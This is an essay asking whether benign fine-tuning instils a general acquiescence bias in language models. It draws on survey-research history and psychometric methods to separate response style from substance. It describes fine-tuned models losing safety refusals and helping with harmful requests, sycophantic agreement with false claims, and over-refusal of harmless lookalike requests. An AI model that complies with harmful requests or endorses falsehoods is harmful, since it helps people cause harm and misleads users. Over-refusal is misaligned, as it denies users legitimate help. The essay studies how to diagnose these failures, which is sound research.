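# Does fine-tuning instil a general acquiescence bias in language models?

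## What would it mean for a language model to have an acquiescence bias?

Developers train chat models such as ChatGPT and Claude to decline harmful requests, such as helping to steal someone's password. A company can accidentally undo part of this training when it trains a finished model further on ordinary, harmless examples. The model may then answer requests that it used to decline. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) drew attention to this problem in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* and suggested two possible explanations. The further training might make the model forget some of what it had learned about safety, or it might upset a balance between helpfulness and harmlessness, since examples of helpfulness push the model only towards being helpful. *DataShield* (2026), which proposes a way to screen training data for examples that weaken refusals, still describes the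 mechanisms as insufficiently explored.

Another possible explanation for lost refusals is acquiescence bias, the tendency of people answering questionnaires to agree with statements regardless of their content. Further training may give a model a similar tendency to go along with whatever the user puts to it. Lost refusals would then be one part of a wider change, the part that safety testers happen to look at. But the change could also be confined to refusals, in which case the resemblance to survey respondents is superficial.

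### How a chat model learns to refuse

Developers first train a language model to predict what comes next in a document, using books, news articles, computer code and web forums (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026, *The Persona Selection Model*). This phase, called pretraining, produces a *base model*. The base model can continue almost any text, including a dialogue between a user and a helpful assistant, but developers have not yet trained it to act as that assistant.

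In *post-training*, the developer supplies dialogues and adjusts the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output, to bring the assistant's replies closer to what the developer wants. Post-training usually includes instruction tuning, which uses example requests with good answers, and learning from preferences, in which people or other models compare answers and training makes the preferred kind more likely. Chat models get most of their tendency to refuse from post-training.

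*Fine-tuning* is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen dataset. Post-training also fits this definition, but here the word mostly means training that happens after a model has learned to refuse, as when a bank adapts a chat model to its customers' questions. Fine-tuning is *benign* if its data contains no harmful requests or harmful answers, whatever its effect on the model.

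A *refusal* is a reply that declines to do what the user asked. The *refusal rate* is the share of a stated set of requests that a model declines, and the *harmful compliance rate* is the share of harmful requests with which it helps. Many papers call the harmful compliance rate the attack success rate, even when the requests involve no attack. The two rates need not add up to 100%, because a model can also ask what the user means or offer a safe alternative. Models sometimes decline harmless requests too, often because the wording resembles something dangerous. For example, "How do I kill a Python process?" is a question about stopping a computer program. Declining such a request is *over-refusal*.

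### Three kinds of agreement

We call people agreeable when they say yes to a statement, take our side or do what we ask. In a language model, these are three different behaviours, and one can change without the others changing.

*Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) defines the bias as a tendency to "endorse any assertion made in a question, regardless of its content", a standard definition from the survey methodologist Jon Krosnick. Asking "Is the weather good?" may therefore draw a different answer from "Is the weather good or bad?" Agreement alone does not show acquiescence, since someone who agrees with ten true statements may be well informed. But someone who agrees that the weather is good and, a minute later, that it is bad is responding to something other than the weather. Good questionnaires therefore word half their items in the opposite direction, a practice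 called balanced keying. Acquiescence is one example of a *response style*, a systematic way of answering that does not depend on the content of the item. Always ticking the middle box is another.

Agreeing is also different from producing the word "yes". A model that answers "yes" to "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" is disagreeing. A model might favour one answer word over the other in every question without having any tendency to agree. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) faces the same difficulty in measuring how ready models are to take an action. It reverses some questions, for instance by asking whether using a tool would be a mistake, so that "no" is the answer in favour of acting.

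Siding with a user's opinion is called *sycophancy*, which means tailoring an answer to what the user believes or wants to hear, at the expense of accuracy or independent judgement. In an example from *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025), a user says that 18 − 12 is 5, and the model repeats the 5 although it would otherwise have answered 6. Researchers also use the word much more widely. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) notes that some studies count agreement with false claims, while others count support for a user's politics, approval of a user's conduct in a personal quarrel, or a failure to question how a user has framed a problem.

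Unlike acquiescence, sycophancy requires a user with a view. An acquiescent model would agree with the statement "18 − 12 is 5" on an anonymous form. A purely sycophantic model would answer 6 on the form, but 5 to a user who believes the answer is 5 and 7 to a user who believes it is 7. When a user doubts a true statement, sycophancy favours rejecting it, while acquiescence favours accepting it. In *Complacent, Not Sycophantic*, Germani and Spitale (2026) object that "sycophancy" implies a motive, which a language model lacks, and prefer "complacency" for a built-in tendency to agree with user input. Their objection is weaker against "acquiescence", which Krosnick defines only as a pattern of answers.

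The remaining kind of agreement is carrying out a request, such as writing a birthday poem when a user asks for one. If a user asks for a message that will trick a relative into revealing a bank password and the model writes it, that is harmful compliance.

### Why requests do not fit the survey analogy easily

Somebody who agrees with "the weather is good" and with its opposite must be wrong at least once, and this contradiction reveals the acquiescence. A request such as "write me a birthday poem" is neither true nor false, so a model can do everything it is asked without contradicting itself. For example, it makes no mistake by writing one speech in favour of a new road and another against it.

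Applying the idea of acquiescence to requests requires a substitute for truth, and harmfulness seems the natural choice. A model whose compliance depends on content will help with harmless requests and decline harmful ones. The less harmfulness affects whether the model complies, the less its compliance depends on content. A harmful request and a harmless lookalike would take the place of a pair of opposite statements. This analogy is workable, but showing that a model has become more compliant in this sense does not show that it has become more inclined to say yes to statements.

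There is some reason to expect a link between agreeing with statements and complying with requests. *Modeling Wording Effects Does Not Help in Recovering Uncontaminated Person Scores* describes a psychological account of acquiescence in which a respondent first accepts a statement automatically in the course of understanding it, and then reconsiders it, which takes effort. A respondent who skips the second step agrees with everything. Refusal could similarly be a check on a default of complying. If a model used the same check for statements and requests, fine-tuning that weakened it would make the model both agree and comply more often. But it is just as easy to imagine separate checks, and whether any model works in either way is an empirical question.

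Psychologists distinguish between different kinds of agreement in people. *The relationship of compliance with immediate and delayed suggestibility* (Gudjonsson, Giostra and colleagues, 2024) concerns how children respond to questioning, a field in which confusing these kinds can contribute to a false confession. It defines compliance as going along with propositions, requests or instructions for some immediate gain, such as pleasing someone or avoiding a confrontation. A compliant person need not privately accept what they go along with, whereas a suggestible person comes to accept what the questioner implied. The two tendencies overlap, but researchers measure them with different tests. For compliance, people answer "true" or "false" to 20 statements, while the suggestibility test consists of a short story followed by questions, most of them misleading. If psychologists need separate tests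 for these tendencies in people, it would be rash to assume that one number can measure their counterparts in a language model.

### Four hypotheses

The *general acquiescence hypothesis* is that fine-tuning strengthens a single tendency to say yes to statements, opinions and requests, regardless of their content. If it is true, the fine-tuned model will refuse fewer harmful requests and fewer harmless requests that resemble them, say yes to more false statements, and agree more often with users' opinions, whatever those opinions are. Because the tendency doesn't depend on content, the model should also say yes more often to the opposites of the false statements.

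Narrower versions of this idea already exist. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) mentions work on models that handle images as well as text, in which researchers attribute lost safety to a "compliance bias" from instruction tuning. In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) distinguish fine-tuning that teaches a local association (how to answer one particular kind of prompt) from fine-tuning that suppresses refusal in general. They use "general" to mean across requests, which leaves open whether the model also becomes more likely to accept false statements, such as that 18 − 12 is 5.

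A *threshold shift confined to refusal* would be a narrower explanation for the lost refusals. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, point out that a refusal rate depends on both how well the model tells harmful from harmless requests (discrimination) and how harmful a request must appear before the model refuses it (the threshold). Fine-tuning might raise only the threshold. The model would then refuse fewer harmful requests and fewer harmless requests that look harmful, but its answers to false statements and to users' opinions would stay the same.

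Alternatively, fine-tuning might damage *the ability to recognise harm*. Zhao and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* that models represent the harmfulness of a request separately from the decision to refuse it, so in principle either could fail without the other. A model that no longer recognised harm would refuse fewer harmful requests, but its refusals of harmless requests that look harmful would not fall as much. It would respond to false statements and users' opinions as before, except perhaps when they concerned harm.

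Harmless requests that resemble harmful ones can show whether fine-tuning has raised a model's threshold for refusing or made it worse at recognising harm. Suppose a model refuses 90 of 100 harmful requests and 20 of 100 harmless lookalikes, and after fine-tuning it refuses only 60 of the harmful ones. Under the usual simplifying assumption that apparent harm follows a bell curve of the same width for both kinds of request, a higher threshold alone would cut refusals of the lookalikes to about 3. If the model still refuses 20 of them, its ability to tell the two kinds apart has roughly halved.

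The last rival is *a broad change of character*. Marks and colleagues suggest thinking of a chat model as simulating a character, the Assistant, whose traits post-training refines. They predict that training on an example will make the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give that answer to that input. Zhong and Li (2026) argue in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* that a model's persona controls whether it expresses a refusal. The predictions depend on the character. A more eager-to-please Assistant would refuse fewer requests of both kinds and side with users' opinions, but it would accept false statements mainly when the user seemed to believe them. A careless or hostile Assistant might help with harmful requests and contradict its users freely.

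This flexibility is also a weakness, because almost any pattern of results fits some character. The hypothesis is testable only if its supporters say in advance which character a given dataset should produce. The eager-to-please version is the hardest to distinguish from general acquiescence. The best way to try is probably to show the model statements that nobody in the conversation has endorsed, together with their opposites. An acquiescent model should accept more of both, but a model that agrees to please the user has no obvious reason to.

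All four hypotheses predict that the model will refuse fewer harmful requests, so we cannot tell which of them apply from the observation that started the inquiry. More than one could be true, since fine-tuning could both raise the threshold for refusal and make the model worse at recognising harm. There are also more mechanical explanations. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists several, including that safety training affects only the first few words of a reply, that it resides in a small share of the parameters, and that models tend to return towards what they learned in pretraining. These explanations concern where the damage occurs inside the model. If safety training affected only the opening words of a model's replies, for example, the model could lose refusals with or without developing an acquiescence bias.

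### Why the answer matters in practice

The choice of repair depends on whether fine-tuning has only moved the model's threshold for refusing or has also weakened its ability to recognise harm. If only the threshold has moved, a developer can move it back, for example by mixing some refusals into the fine-tuning data or adding standing instructions to be more careful. If the model has lost some of its ability to recognise harm, these measures will make it refuse more harmless requests along with the harmful ones. It would need training on harmful and harmless requests that look alike, so that it relearns the difference.

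If fine-tuning has changed the model's character, a different remedy is needed. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes patterns of activity inside a model that correspond to traits such as sycophancy. Developers can monitor these patterns during training and use them to flag data likely to shift a trait. They can also add the unwanted pattern artificially during training, so that fitting the data requires less change to the model's parameters in that direction. If the problem is general acquiescence, adding refusals to the training data would treat only one symptom. The data would also need examples in which the assistant corrects a false statement or disagrees with a user. The diagnosis also affects what data filtering can achieve. *DataShield* measures how far fine-tuning examples shift a model along a "compliance direction". Removing the worst examples would also protect the model's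 honesty about facts only if that direction is related to how the model responds to statements as well as requests.

The answer also determines what a safety test can reveal. Many tests send only harmful requests. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue that such a test cannot distinguish a model that refuses because a request is harmful from one that refuses anything that looks similar, and they recommend sending matched harmless requests too. A test with both kinds of request should be enough to expose a threshold shift or a loss of recognition.

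Restoring a model's refusals would not be enough to remove a general acquiescence bias. Qi and colleagues imagine a customer who fine-tunes a model as an educational chatbot for high school students and trusts that its original safety training is still in place, and they worry that the chatbot will produce harmful content. Suppose the customer checks, finds that the chatbot refuses less often, and restores its refusals with a few hundred extra examples. If the fine-tuning had also made the chatbot more willing to accept whatever it reads, it would pass the refusal test but still tell a student that a wrong answer is right.

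## How did survey researchers learn to detect agreement regardless of content?

Psychologists began to worry seriously about acquiescence in the 1950s, when critics argued that a famous test of fascist sympathies largely measured people's readiness to agree.

### The dispute over the F scale

Sanford, Adorno and colleagues presented the F scale (F for fascism) in *The Authoritarian Personality* (1950), a study of why some people are receptive to fascism and antisemitism. Martin (2001), in *The Authoritarian Personality, 50 Years Later*, explains that they meant the scale to measure prejudice indirectly, since antisemites and racists might not admit their views if asked outright. The items therefore dealt with topics such as manners and child-rearing, as in "Obedience and respect for authority are the most important virtues children should learn." Every item was worded so that agreeing with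 it raised the respondent's authoritarianism score.

A high score could therefore come from someone who believed in obedience or someone who tended to agree with any confident generalisation. The same ambiguity affected the F scale's positive correlations with measures of dogmatism, rigidity and xenophobia, which seemed to confirm that these traits belong together. If two questionnaires both count agreement towards a high score, people who agree with everything will score high on both, even if the traits are unrelated. *The Measurement of Authoritarian Attitudes* warned that acquiescence might contribute more to these correlations than the content of the items did.

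Bernard Bass tested this suspicion in 1955. Bergquist's *The Authoritarian Personality I*, a later review that shares the book's title, describes his method. Bass wrote a second questionnaire, the G scale, using statements opposite to those in the F scale, and discarded pairs that turned out not to be real opposites. He then measured how far each person agreed with the statements on both scales. By his analysis, acquiescence accounted for about three quarters of the reliable differences between people's F scores, and authoritarian beliefs for a quarter.

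Milton Rokeach, who studied dogmatism, disputed this reading. He suggested that some people agree with both a statement and its reversal because they have "a weak need for logical consistency", an explanation that *Double agreement with reversed items* (1970) quotes as a rival to acquiescence. In his view, the contradiction is evidence of how authoritarians think, and researchers who correct for it discard that evidence. *Authoritarianism Scales And Response Bias* defended a limited form of the acquiescence explanation against him. It held that people lean towards agreeing when they are uncertain, and attributed the problem to the F scale's ambiguous items and one-way scoring. It found no comparable problem in the MMPI, a long clinical questionnaire on which people mark statements about themselves true or false.

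Several studies had found less educated people to be more authoritarian, but in *The American Voter* (1960), Campbell and colleagues argued that less educated respondents were simply more likely to agree with whatever they read. Researchers could not have distinguished these explanations using only forward-keyed items, on which agreement counts as authoritarian.

### Wording half the items the other way

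Balanced keying removes much of this ambiguity. Suppose we pair the forward-keyed item about obedience with a reverse-keyed one, such as "Children should learn to question people in authority." A respondent earns one point for agreeing with the obedience item and one for disagreeing with the questioning item. We also count how many of the two items they agree with.

| Respondent | Obedience item | Questioning item | Authoritarianism (0–2) | Agreements (0–2) |
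|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values obedience | agree | disagree | 2 | 1 |
| Values questioning | disagree | agree | 0 | 1 |
| Agrees with everything | agree | agree | 1 | 2 |
| Disagrees with everything | disagree | disagree | 1 | 0 |

If both items had praised obedience, a person who agrees with everything would have scored 2, the same as a person who values obedience. With balanced keying, their scores differ, and counting their agreements shows why. Two items are too few, because a sensible person might think that children should learn both respect and scepticism. Over 20 or 30 items, a surplus of agreement is harder to explain as sincere opinion.

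However, balancing does not reveal what acquiescent people think. It puts them in the middle of the scale, where Krosnick (2009) points out that most of them probably do not belong. If they had answered thoughtfully, they might have been strongly for or against obedience. Balancing keeps acquiescence from being mistaken for authoritarianism, but working out how much of each score is style takes some arithmetic.

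A questionnaire with items keyed in only one direction can also hide a real relationship. *True or False* (Primi, 2024) compared students' answers to a questionnaire on social and emotional skills with their scores on a standardised test of language and mathematics. The questionnaire had three forward-keyed and three reverse-keyed items for each skill. Scales built from only the reverse-keyed items predicted test scores almost twice as well as those built from only the forward-keyed items, and correcting for acquiescence narrowed this gap. The gap probably arose because students who acquiesce tend to do worse on such tests. Forward-keyed items make these students look more diligent than they are, which weakens the link between diligence and achievement, while reverse-keyed items make them look less diligent, which exaggerates it.

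Researchers on authoritarianism eventually adopted balanced scales, though not consistently. *A Shorter Version of the RWA Scale*, a page from The Authoritarians about a successor to the F scale, criticizes other researchers for cutting the questionnaire down to a few items without keeping the balance.

### Is there such a thing as a yeasayer?

Balanced keying can show that people acquiesced on one questionnaire, but psychologists argued for decades about whether the same people acquiesce everywhere.

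The educational psychologist Lee Cronbach described the general problem before the F scale appeared. The encyclopedia entry *Response Sets* gives his 1946 definition of a response set as a habit or temporary disposition that leads someone to answer differently than they would if the same content came in a different form. Examples include tending to agree and guessing freely instead of leaving blanks. In a 1950 paper, Cronbach argued that response sets have most influence when questions are hard or ambiguous, and he advised test designers to choose formats that leave less room for them, such as multiple choice. Messick (1966), in *The Psychology of Acquiescence*, confirms that psychologists first thought of acquiescence as a difference in how likely people are to agree with items they don't know how to answer. For example, a student who marks "true" whenever in doubt will do so much more often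 in a hard exam than in an easy one.

In "Yeasayers and Naysayers" (1960), Arthur Couch and Kenneth Keniston treated the tendency to agree as a personality trait. They measured it by adding up how strongly people agreed with a large and varied collection of statements. *Yeasayers*, who agreed with a great deal, seemed to them impulsive and emotionally expressive, while *naysayers* seemed controlled and cautious. If Couch and Keniston were right, a person's tendency to agree should persist from one questionnaire to the next, and researchers could identify the yeasayers and adjust their answers.

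Leonard Rorer rejected this picture in "The Great Response-Style Myth" (1965). He granted that people favour one answer when they are guessing, but doubted that such habits matter much when people describe their own personality or attitudes, because then they have something to report. He also objected that agreeing with a statement and its supposed reversal proves little unless the two really are opposites. According to *Acquiescent Response Tendency* (2005), critics of balanced scales most eagerly took up his point that different measures of acquiescence often show little correlation with one another. If acquiescence were a single general tendency, the people who agree most on one questionnaire should also agree most on others.

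Later evidence partly supports Rorer on this point. Krosnick (1999), in *Survey Research*, averaged the correlations from dozens of studies that measured acquiescence on two sets of items about different things. The average was 0.34 for agree/disagree questions, 0.37 for true/false questions and only 0.16 for yes/no questions. A correlation of 0.34 means that one measure accounts for about 12% of the variation in the other. Unreliable measurement lowers these figures somewhat, so the true overlap is larger, but most of what makes a person acquiesce on one set of items evidently does not carry over to another. This fits the conclusion that Damarin and Messick (1965) drew from the early studies in *Response Styles as Personality Variables*, that more than one basic disposition lies behind the various measures of acquiescence.

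Questionnaires with one-way wording are still a problem. Acquiescence can distort the results of a particular questionnaire whether or not it reflects a general trait, and *Acquiescent Response Tendency* argues that it has correlates of its own, so any finding from an unbalanced scale has at least two possible explanations. Rorer's criticism applies to the claim that acquiescence is a general trait. Finding acquiescence on one balanced questionnaire does not establish a general tendency to agree. The same respondents must show high acquiescence across several different measures.

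### Why people acquiesce

Sociologists have tended to explain acquiescence as deference. A respondent who sees the interviewer as higher in status may, out of courtesy, agree with what looks like the interviewer's own assertion. If so, people of lower social status should acquiesce more. Krosnick reports that some studies found this and just as many did not.

Psychologists have more often treated acquiescence as a stable trait of people who are agreeable in general and answer questionnaires the same way. It is fairly stable over months, with repeated measurements correlating at about 0.75 after one month and 0.67 after four, but the correlation falls to 0.35 after four years, which is low for a personality trait. People also acquiesce to a more similar degree on items close together in a questionnaire than on items far apart, as they might if acquiescence varied with mood. Still, people who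 acquiesce tend to be slightly more sociable and cooperative than others.

Krosnick's own explanation is *satisficing*, the economist Herbert Simon's word for settling for an answer that is good enough. To answer a question properly, people have to work out what it means, search their memory, combine what they find into a judgement, and translate that judgement into one of the options. Most people look for reasons to agree before reasons to disagree, so those who tire and stop partway will have found mainly reasons to agree. This fits the two-step account from the previous section, in which people accept a statement in the course of understanding it and reconsider afterwards. Other respondents skip the memory search and the judgement and say "agree" because it is the polite and easy answer.

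The evidence for satisficing is broader than the evidence for the other two explanations. People acquiesce more when a question is difficult, when they are tired from answering earlier ones, and when someone has encouraged them to guess. They also do it more on the telephone than face to face, perhaps because they feel less accountable. Acquiescence is more common among people with weaker cognitive skills and among those who do not enjoy thinking. Krosnick admits that people do not acquiesce more on topics they care little about, or when they hold their opinions with less confidence, which fits the theory poorly. He is also reviewing his own theory, and some of this evidence can be explained in other ways. For example, someone with little schooling may agree out of deference as easily as out of fatigue. The effects of difficulty and tiredness are harder to explain by status or personality,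 because difficulty and tiredness can vary within one interview while the respondent's status and personality stay the same.

If acquiescence were a form of social submission, people who agree with statements should also give way to others in everyday life. A few early studies found that acquiescent respondents were more likely to conform to other people's views and comply with their requests, but Krosnick counts more studies that looked for this pattern and did not find it. Most of the results in Stricker's (1962) *Acquiescence and Social Desirability Response Sets, Item Characteristics, and Conformity* also did not fit the idea of acquiescence as conformity. Agreement on a questionnaire is therefore a poor guide to whether a person will comply with requests, yet the general acquiescence hypothesis proposes that the two are connected in language models.

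### How large the effect is

Krosnick estimates the average effect at about 10%, from several kinds of comparison. Across ten studies, 52% of people agreed with an assertion but 42% disagreed with its opposite. In eight other studies, the share who agreed with an assertion was 14 percentage points higher than the share who chose the same view when the question offered both sides. In seven studies that gave people both a statement and its reversal, 22% agreed with both and 10% disagreed with both.

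If some answers were automatic agreement and all the rest were sincere, the gap between 52% and 42% would equal the share of automatic answers. Those answers could come from a few people who agree constantly or from many who do so now and then, so the figure does not mean that one person in ten agrees with everything. The modest correlations between questionnaires suggest that most automatic answers come from people who give them only now and then.

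The effect can be much larger on particular questions. In *Acquiescence Bias Inflates Estimates of Conspiratorial Beliefs and Political Misperceptions* (2023, corrected 2025), Hill and Roberts asked people in the United States and China about rumours, conspiracy theories and political facts. They randomly gave each respondent one of two versions of each question. Some had to say whether it was true that "Pope Francis endorsed Donald Trump", others whether it was true that he "DID NOT" endorse him. Without acquiescence, the share who answer "true" to the claim should match the share who answer "false" to its denial, apart from chance. On 52 of the 53 questions, more people seemed to believe the claim when believers had to answer "true". On one American question, 64% seemed to believe that the FBI director had told Congress about new Clinton emails on a certain date in October 2016, but only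 22% did when the question stated the opposite. Paying people for correct answers did not eliminate the bias.

Hill and Roberts first reported that less educated people acquiesced more, in line with older research. Other researchers then noticed that the survey company had entered the education level of 14 respondents as −3105. With these respondents removed, the relationship reversed, and people with postgraduate degrees seemed the most acquiescent. To find out why, Cruz, Bouyamourn and Ornstein (2026), in *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias*, repeated the American experiment with 2,193 people on the same online platform and 3,036 on a panel with a better reputation. On the original platform, the average gap between the two versions was about 12 points, close to the 15 points in the original data, and the reversed link with education appeared again. On the better panel, the gap was 5 points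 and the link disappeared. Cruz and colleagues conclude that the link was caused by inattentive and dishonest respondents, some of whom had probably invented their degrees.

Carelessness alone would not produce this gap. Someone who picks "true" and "false" at random will seem to believe half of all conspiracy theories, whichever version they are shown. The gap appears only if careless people favour "true", as satisficing predicts. However, measured acquiescence more than halved when researchers changed the supplier of respondents. The 10% estimate is an average over particular people and questions, and we should not assume it holds for others.

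### When the reversed item is the problem

Agreeing with both a statement and its reversal is evidence of acquiescence only if people understood the two statements and the statements conflict, and researchers can't safely assume either condition.

Reversed items often contain a "not", and people find negations tiring and easy to get wrong, as Krosnick notes in the 2009 chapter. Someone who loves parties might miss the "don't" in "I don't enjoy socialising", agree with both versions, and look like an acquiescer. This mistake is called misresponse. A person who hates parties and makes the same mistake will disagree with both versions. Misresponse can therefore produce double agreement or double disagreement, depending on whether the statement applies to the person, whereas acquiescence produces only double agreement. This is why the 10% who disagreed with both versions in Krosnick's seven studies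 matter as much as the 22% who agreed with both, some of whom had probably just misread.

Subtracting one figure from the other does not fully solve the problem. If most people like parties, misreading alone will produce a surplus of double agreement. Researchers can guard against this by mixing statements that most respondents accept with statements that most reject. In Hill and Roberts's American experiment, apparent belief averaged about half across the two versions, so the effects of misreading should have roughly cancelled out and cannot account for a gap of 15 points.

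Weijters and Baumgartner's 2012 review of misresponse distinguishes negating an item from reversing it. "I am not talkative" reverses "I am talkative" by negation, "I am quiet" reverses it without negation, and "I am not quiet" contains a negation but is not a reversal. Replacing "not talkative" with "quiet" makes the item easier to read, but "talkative" and "quiet" are not strict opposites, since a person can be talkative with friends and quiet at work. Bass's critics could say the same about many statements on authority. Bentler, Jackson and Messick argued in 1971 that the two kinds of reversal also detect different habits. Some people agree with statements of every kind. Others accept any description of themselves, so they agree that they are talkative and that they are quiet, but disagree that they are *not* talkative. A questionnaire that reverses items only with "not" would miss the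 second habit.

Question versions that were not exact opposites do not seem to explain the results on conspiracy beliefs. Hill and Roberts found an average gap of 8.9 points on the 35 questions where one version simply negated the other, slightly more than the 7.3 points on questions with looser reversals.

Disagreement with even a single statement can be hard to interpret. People may disagree with Krosnick's example, "I am usually pretty calm", because they are never calm or because they always are. He recommends dropping agree/disagree questions and asking directly how calm someone is, or offering both views and letting people choose between them. But the order of the choices can also bias answers, because people who want to save effort tend to pick options near the top of a printed list, or the last ones they hear when an interviewer reads them aloud. Researchers can deal with this bias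 much as they deal with acquiescence, by giving half the respondents the options in the opposite order.

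## How can response style be separated from substance in numbers?

Balanced keying reveals acquiescence, but counting agreements does not show how a person would have answered without it. Working that out requires a model of how an answer comes about. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, use a simple model that applies to both people and language models.

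### Splitting an answer into its parts

Suppose someone rates statements about authority from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The model treats each rating as a sum:

x = m + k(θ − m) + b + ε

- x is the rating.
- m is the midpoint of the scale, here 3.
- θ (theta) is the person's position on the trait, on the same scale as the ratings, so 5 means very authoritarian.
- k is the keying of the item: +1 for a forward-keyed item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one.
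- b is the person's response bias. A positive b moves every rating towards agreement, whatever the item, and a negative b moves every rating towards disagreement.
- ε (epsilon) is noise, meaning anything peculiar to that one rating, such as an odd phrase or a moment's inattention.

For a forward-keyed item the equation becomes x = θ + b + ε, and for a reverse-keyed item it becomes x = 2m − θ + b + ε. The trait pushes the two kinds of rating in opposite directions, while the bias pushes them in the same direction. If we average over enough items for the noise to cancel out, we get:

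forward mean = θ + b

reverse mean = 2m − θ + b

Subtracting the reverse mean from the forward mean eliminates b, and adding the two means eliminates θ. Rearranging gives an estimate of each:

θ = m + ½(forward mean − reverse mean)

b = ½(forward mean + reverse mean) − m

Suppose someone's mean is 4.2 on the forward-keyed items and 3.4 on the reverse-keyed items. Half the difference is 0.4, so the trait score is 3.4, slightly on the authoritarian side of the midpoint of 3. Half the sum is 3.8, so the bias is +0.8. The forward-keyed items alone would have given a trait score of 4.2, while the reverse-keyed items alone would have given 2.6 (3.4 flipped), on the other side of the midpoint.

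*Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (Sühr, Samadi and colleagues, 2023) defines "agree bias" as the forward mean minus the flipped reverse mean. This is twice b (in this example, 4.2 − 2.6 = 1.6), so we need to halve the paper's figures before comparing them with estimates of b.

The estimate of b includes anything that raises both means. If the reverse-keyed items are so mild that nearly everyone accepts them ("Children should sometimes ask questions"), b will be positive even for people who never acquiesce. This matters less when we compare a language model's answers to the same items before and after fine-tuning, because error from the items' wording affects both estimates and mostly cancels out in the difference.

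Errors from misreading are harder to remove. Suppose a person with a trait of 4 and no bias overlooks the "not" in 30% of the reverse-keyed items. Their forward mean is 4 and their reverse mean is 2.6 instead of 2, so b is +0.3. If a person with a trait of 2 makes the same mistakes, b is −0.3. Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning does not remove these errors if fine-tuning changed how often the model misreads items.

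A preference for high numbers would also raise b, although it has nothing to do with agreeing. Meyer and colleagues suggest reversing the scale on half of the items, so that 5 sometimes means "strongly disagree", but they have not tested this. Reversing the scale should cancel out a preference for the number 5 but not a preference for the answer "agree", so researchers would still need reverse-keyed items.

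### What differences between respondents reveal

The same equations show whether respondents differ mainly in their traits or in their biases. The *covariance* of two quantities is positive if they tend to rise and fall together from one respondent to the next, and negative if one tends to rise as the other falls. A quantity's covariance with itself is its variance, a measure of how widely it is spread. Leaving out the constant 2m, which does not vary, the covariance of the two means is:

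Cov(θ + b, −θ + b) = −Var(θ) + Cov(θ, b) − Cov(b, θ) + Var(b) = Var(b) − Var(θ)

Noise does not contribute to the covariance between the forward and reverse means because it is assumed to be unrelated across items. If people differ mainly in how authoritarian they are, those with high forward means have low reverse means, and the covariance is negative. The covariance is positive if they differ mainly in how readily they agree, because the same people then have high means on both.

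If the trait and the bias are also uncorrelated, the share of the differences due to bias is (1 + ρ)/2, where ρ is the correlation between the two means. A correlation of −0.74 implies a share of 13%. Meyer and colleagues put this share at 9–16% for people and 81–90% for 56 chat models, depending on the personality trait.

However, bias could account for a large share of the differences between models even if the models don't tend to agree overall, because half could lean towards agreement and half towards disagreement. Conversely, if every model had a bias of +0.8, the variance of the bias would be zero and this method would detect none. To find out whether fine-tuning makes a model more acquiescent, we have to estimate b for that model before and after.

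### Correcting the scores

The simplest correction is to subtract each person's average rating over a balanced set of items. The trait cancels out of this average, leaving m + b, which is 3.8 in the example. Subtracting 3.8 from the forward mean of 4.2 and the reverse mean of 3.4 leaves +0.4 and −0.4, which reflect only the trait.

This works only if the items are balanced. If three quarters of them are forward-keyed, the average contains half of the trait, and subtracting it removes substance along with style. The method also assumes that a person's bias is the same on every item, which fits poorly with the evidence that people acquiesce more when questions are hard. Short questionnaires make the correction imprecise. If the noise in a single rating is about one point, the estimate of b will typically be off by about 0.3 with ten items and 0.1 with a hundred.

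*Factor analysis* is a more flexible correction. It explains the correlations among many items with a few unobserved variables, or factors, and estimates how strongly each item reflects each factor (its loading). In 2000, Jaak Billiet and McKee McClendon proposed including a style factor with the same loading on every item, whichever way the item is keyed. They used balanced sets of items on two topics, so the style factor had to account for agreement on both. It closely matched a simple count of each person's agreements. In 2006, Alberto Maydeu-Olivares and Donna Coffman described an equivalent approach, random-intercept factor analysis. It gives each respondent a starting point that raises or lowers all their answers equally, which is another way of describing b.

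With a style factor, items need not measure the trait equally well, since their loadings on the trait can differ. But the equal loadings on the style factor again assume that acquiescence shifts every item by the same amount, and researchers usually also assume that style and trait are uncorrelated. The method needs many respondents, which is difficult when each language model counts as one. It also usually allows each item its own average rating, which absorbs any acquiescence that all the respondents share. To show with a style factor that fine-tuning had raised acquiescence, researchers would have to assume that the items work the same way before and after.

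Forced-choice questions ask respondents which of two statements, such as "I am talkative" and "I am organised", describes them better, instead of asking them to rate each one separately. If acquiescence adds the same amount b to the appeal of both statements, it cancels in the comparison.

Respondents choosing between two statements can still pick the one that sounds more admirable, so the statements should be equally desirable. Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, asked two language models to rate the desirability of 98 personality statements from 1 to 9. The researchers chose 30 pairs of statements about different traits, with the two statements in each pair differing in desirability by at most 0.18 points. Nine language models answered as 50 invented characters, under instructions either to be honest or to make the best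 possible impression. The instruction to impress distorted scores much less with the matched pairs than with ordinary ratings, and the answers still largely reflected the characters' intended personalities.

Scoring forced choices is harder than scoring ratings. If we count how often someone picks the statements about each trait, every point for sociability is a point lost for diligence, so someone high on both traits can get the same scores as someone low on both. Okada and colleagues avoid this with Thurstonian scoring, which treats each choice as a comparison between the hidden appeal of two statements and estimates how that appeal depends on the respondent's traits. These scores can be compared between respondents if the assumed relationship is right and a statement's appeal does not depend on the statement next to it.

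Forced choice removes the acquiescence term b instead of measuring it, so it cannot show whether fine-tuning has increased acquiescence, but it is useful as a control. If a model endorses more statements after fine-tuning when asked to agree or disagree, but makes the same choices as before when asked to choose between statements, fine-tuning has probably changed its response style.

### Refusal tests with one-way keying

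A test of only harmful requests has the same defect as the F scale. Every item is keyed in the same direction, because refusing always counts as safe. Harmless requests that resemble harmful ones can serve as reverse-keyed items.

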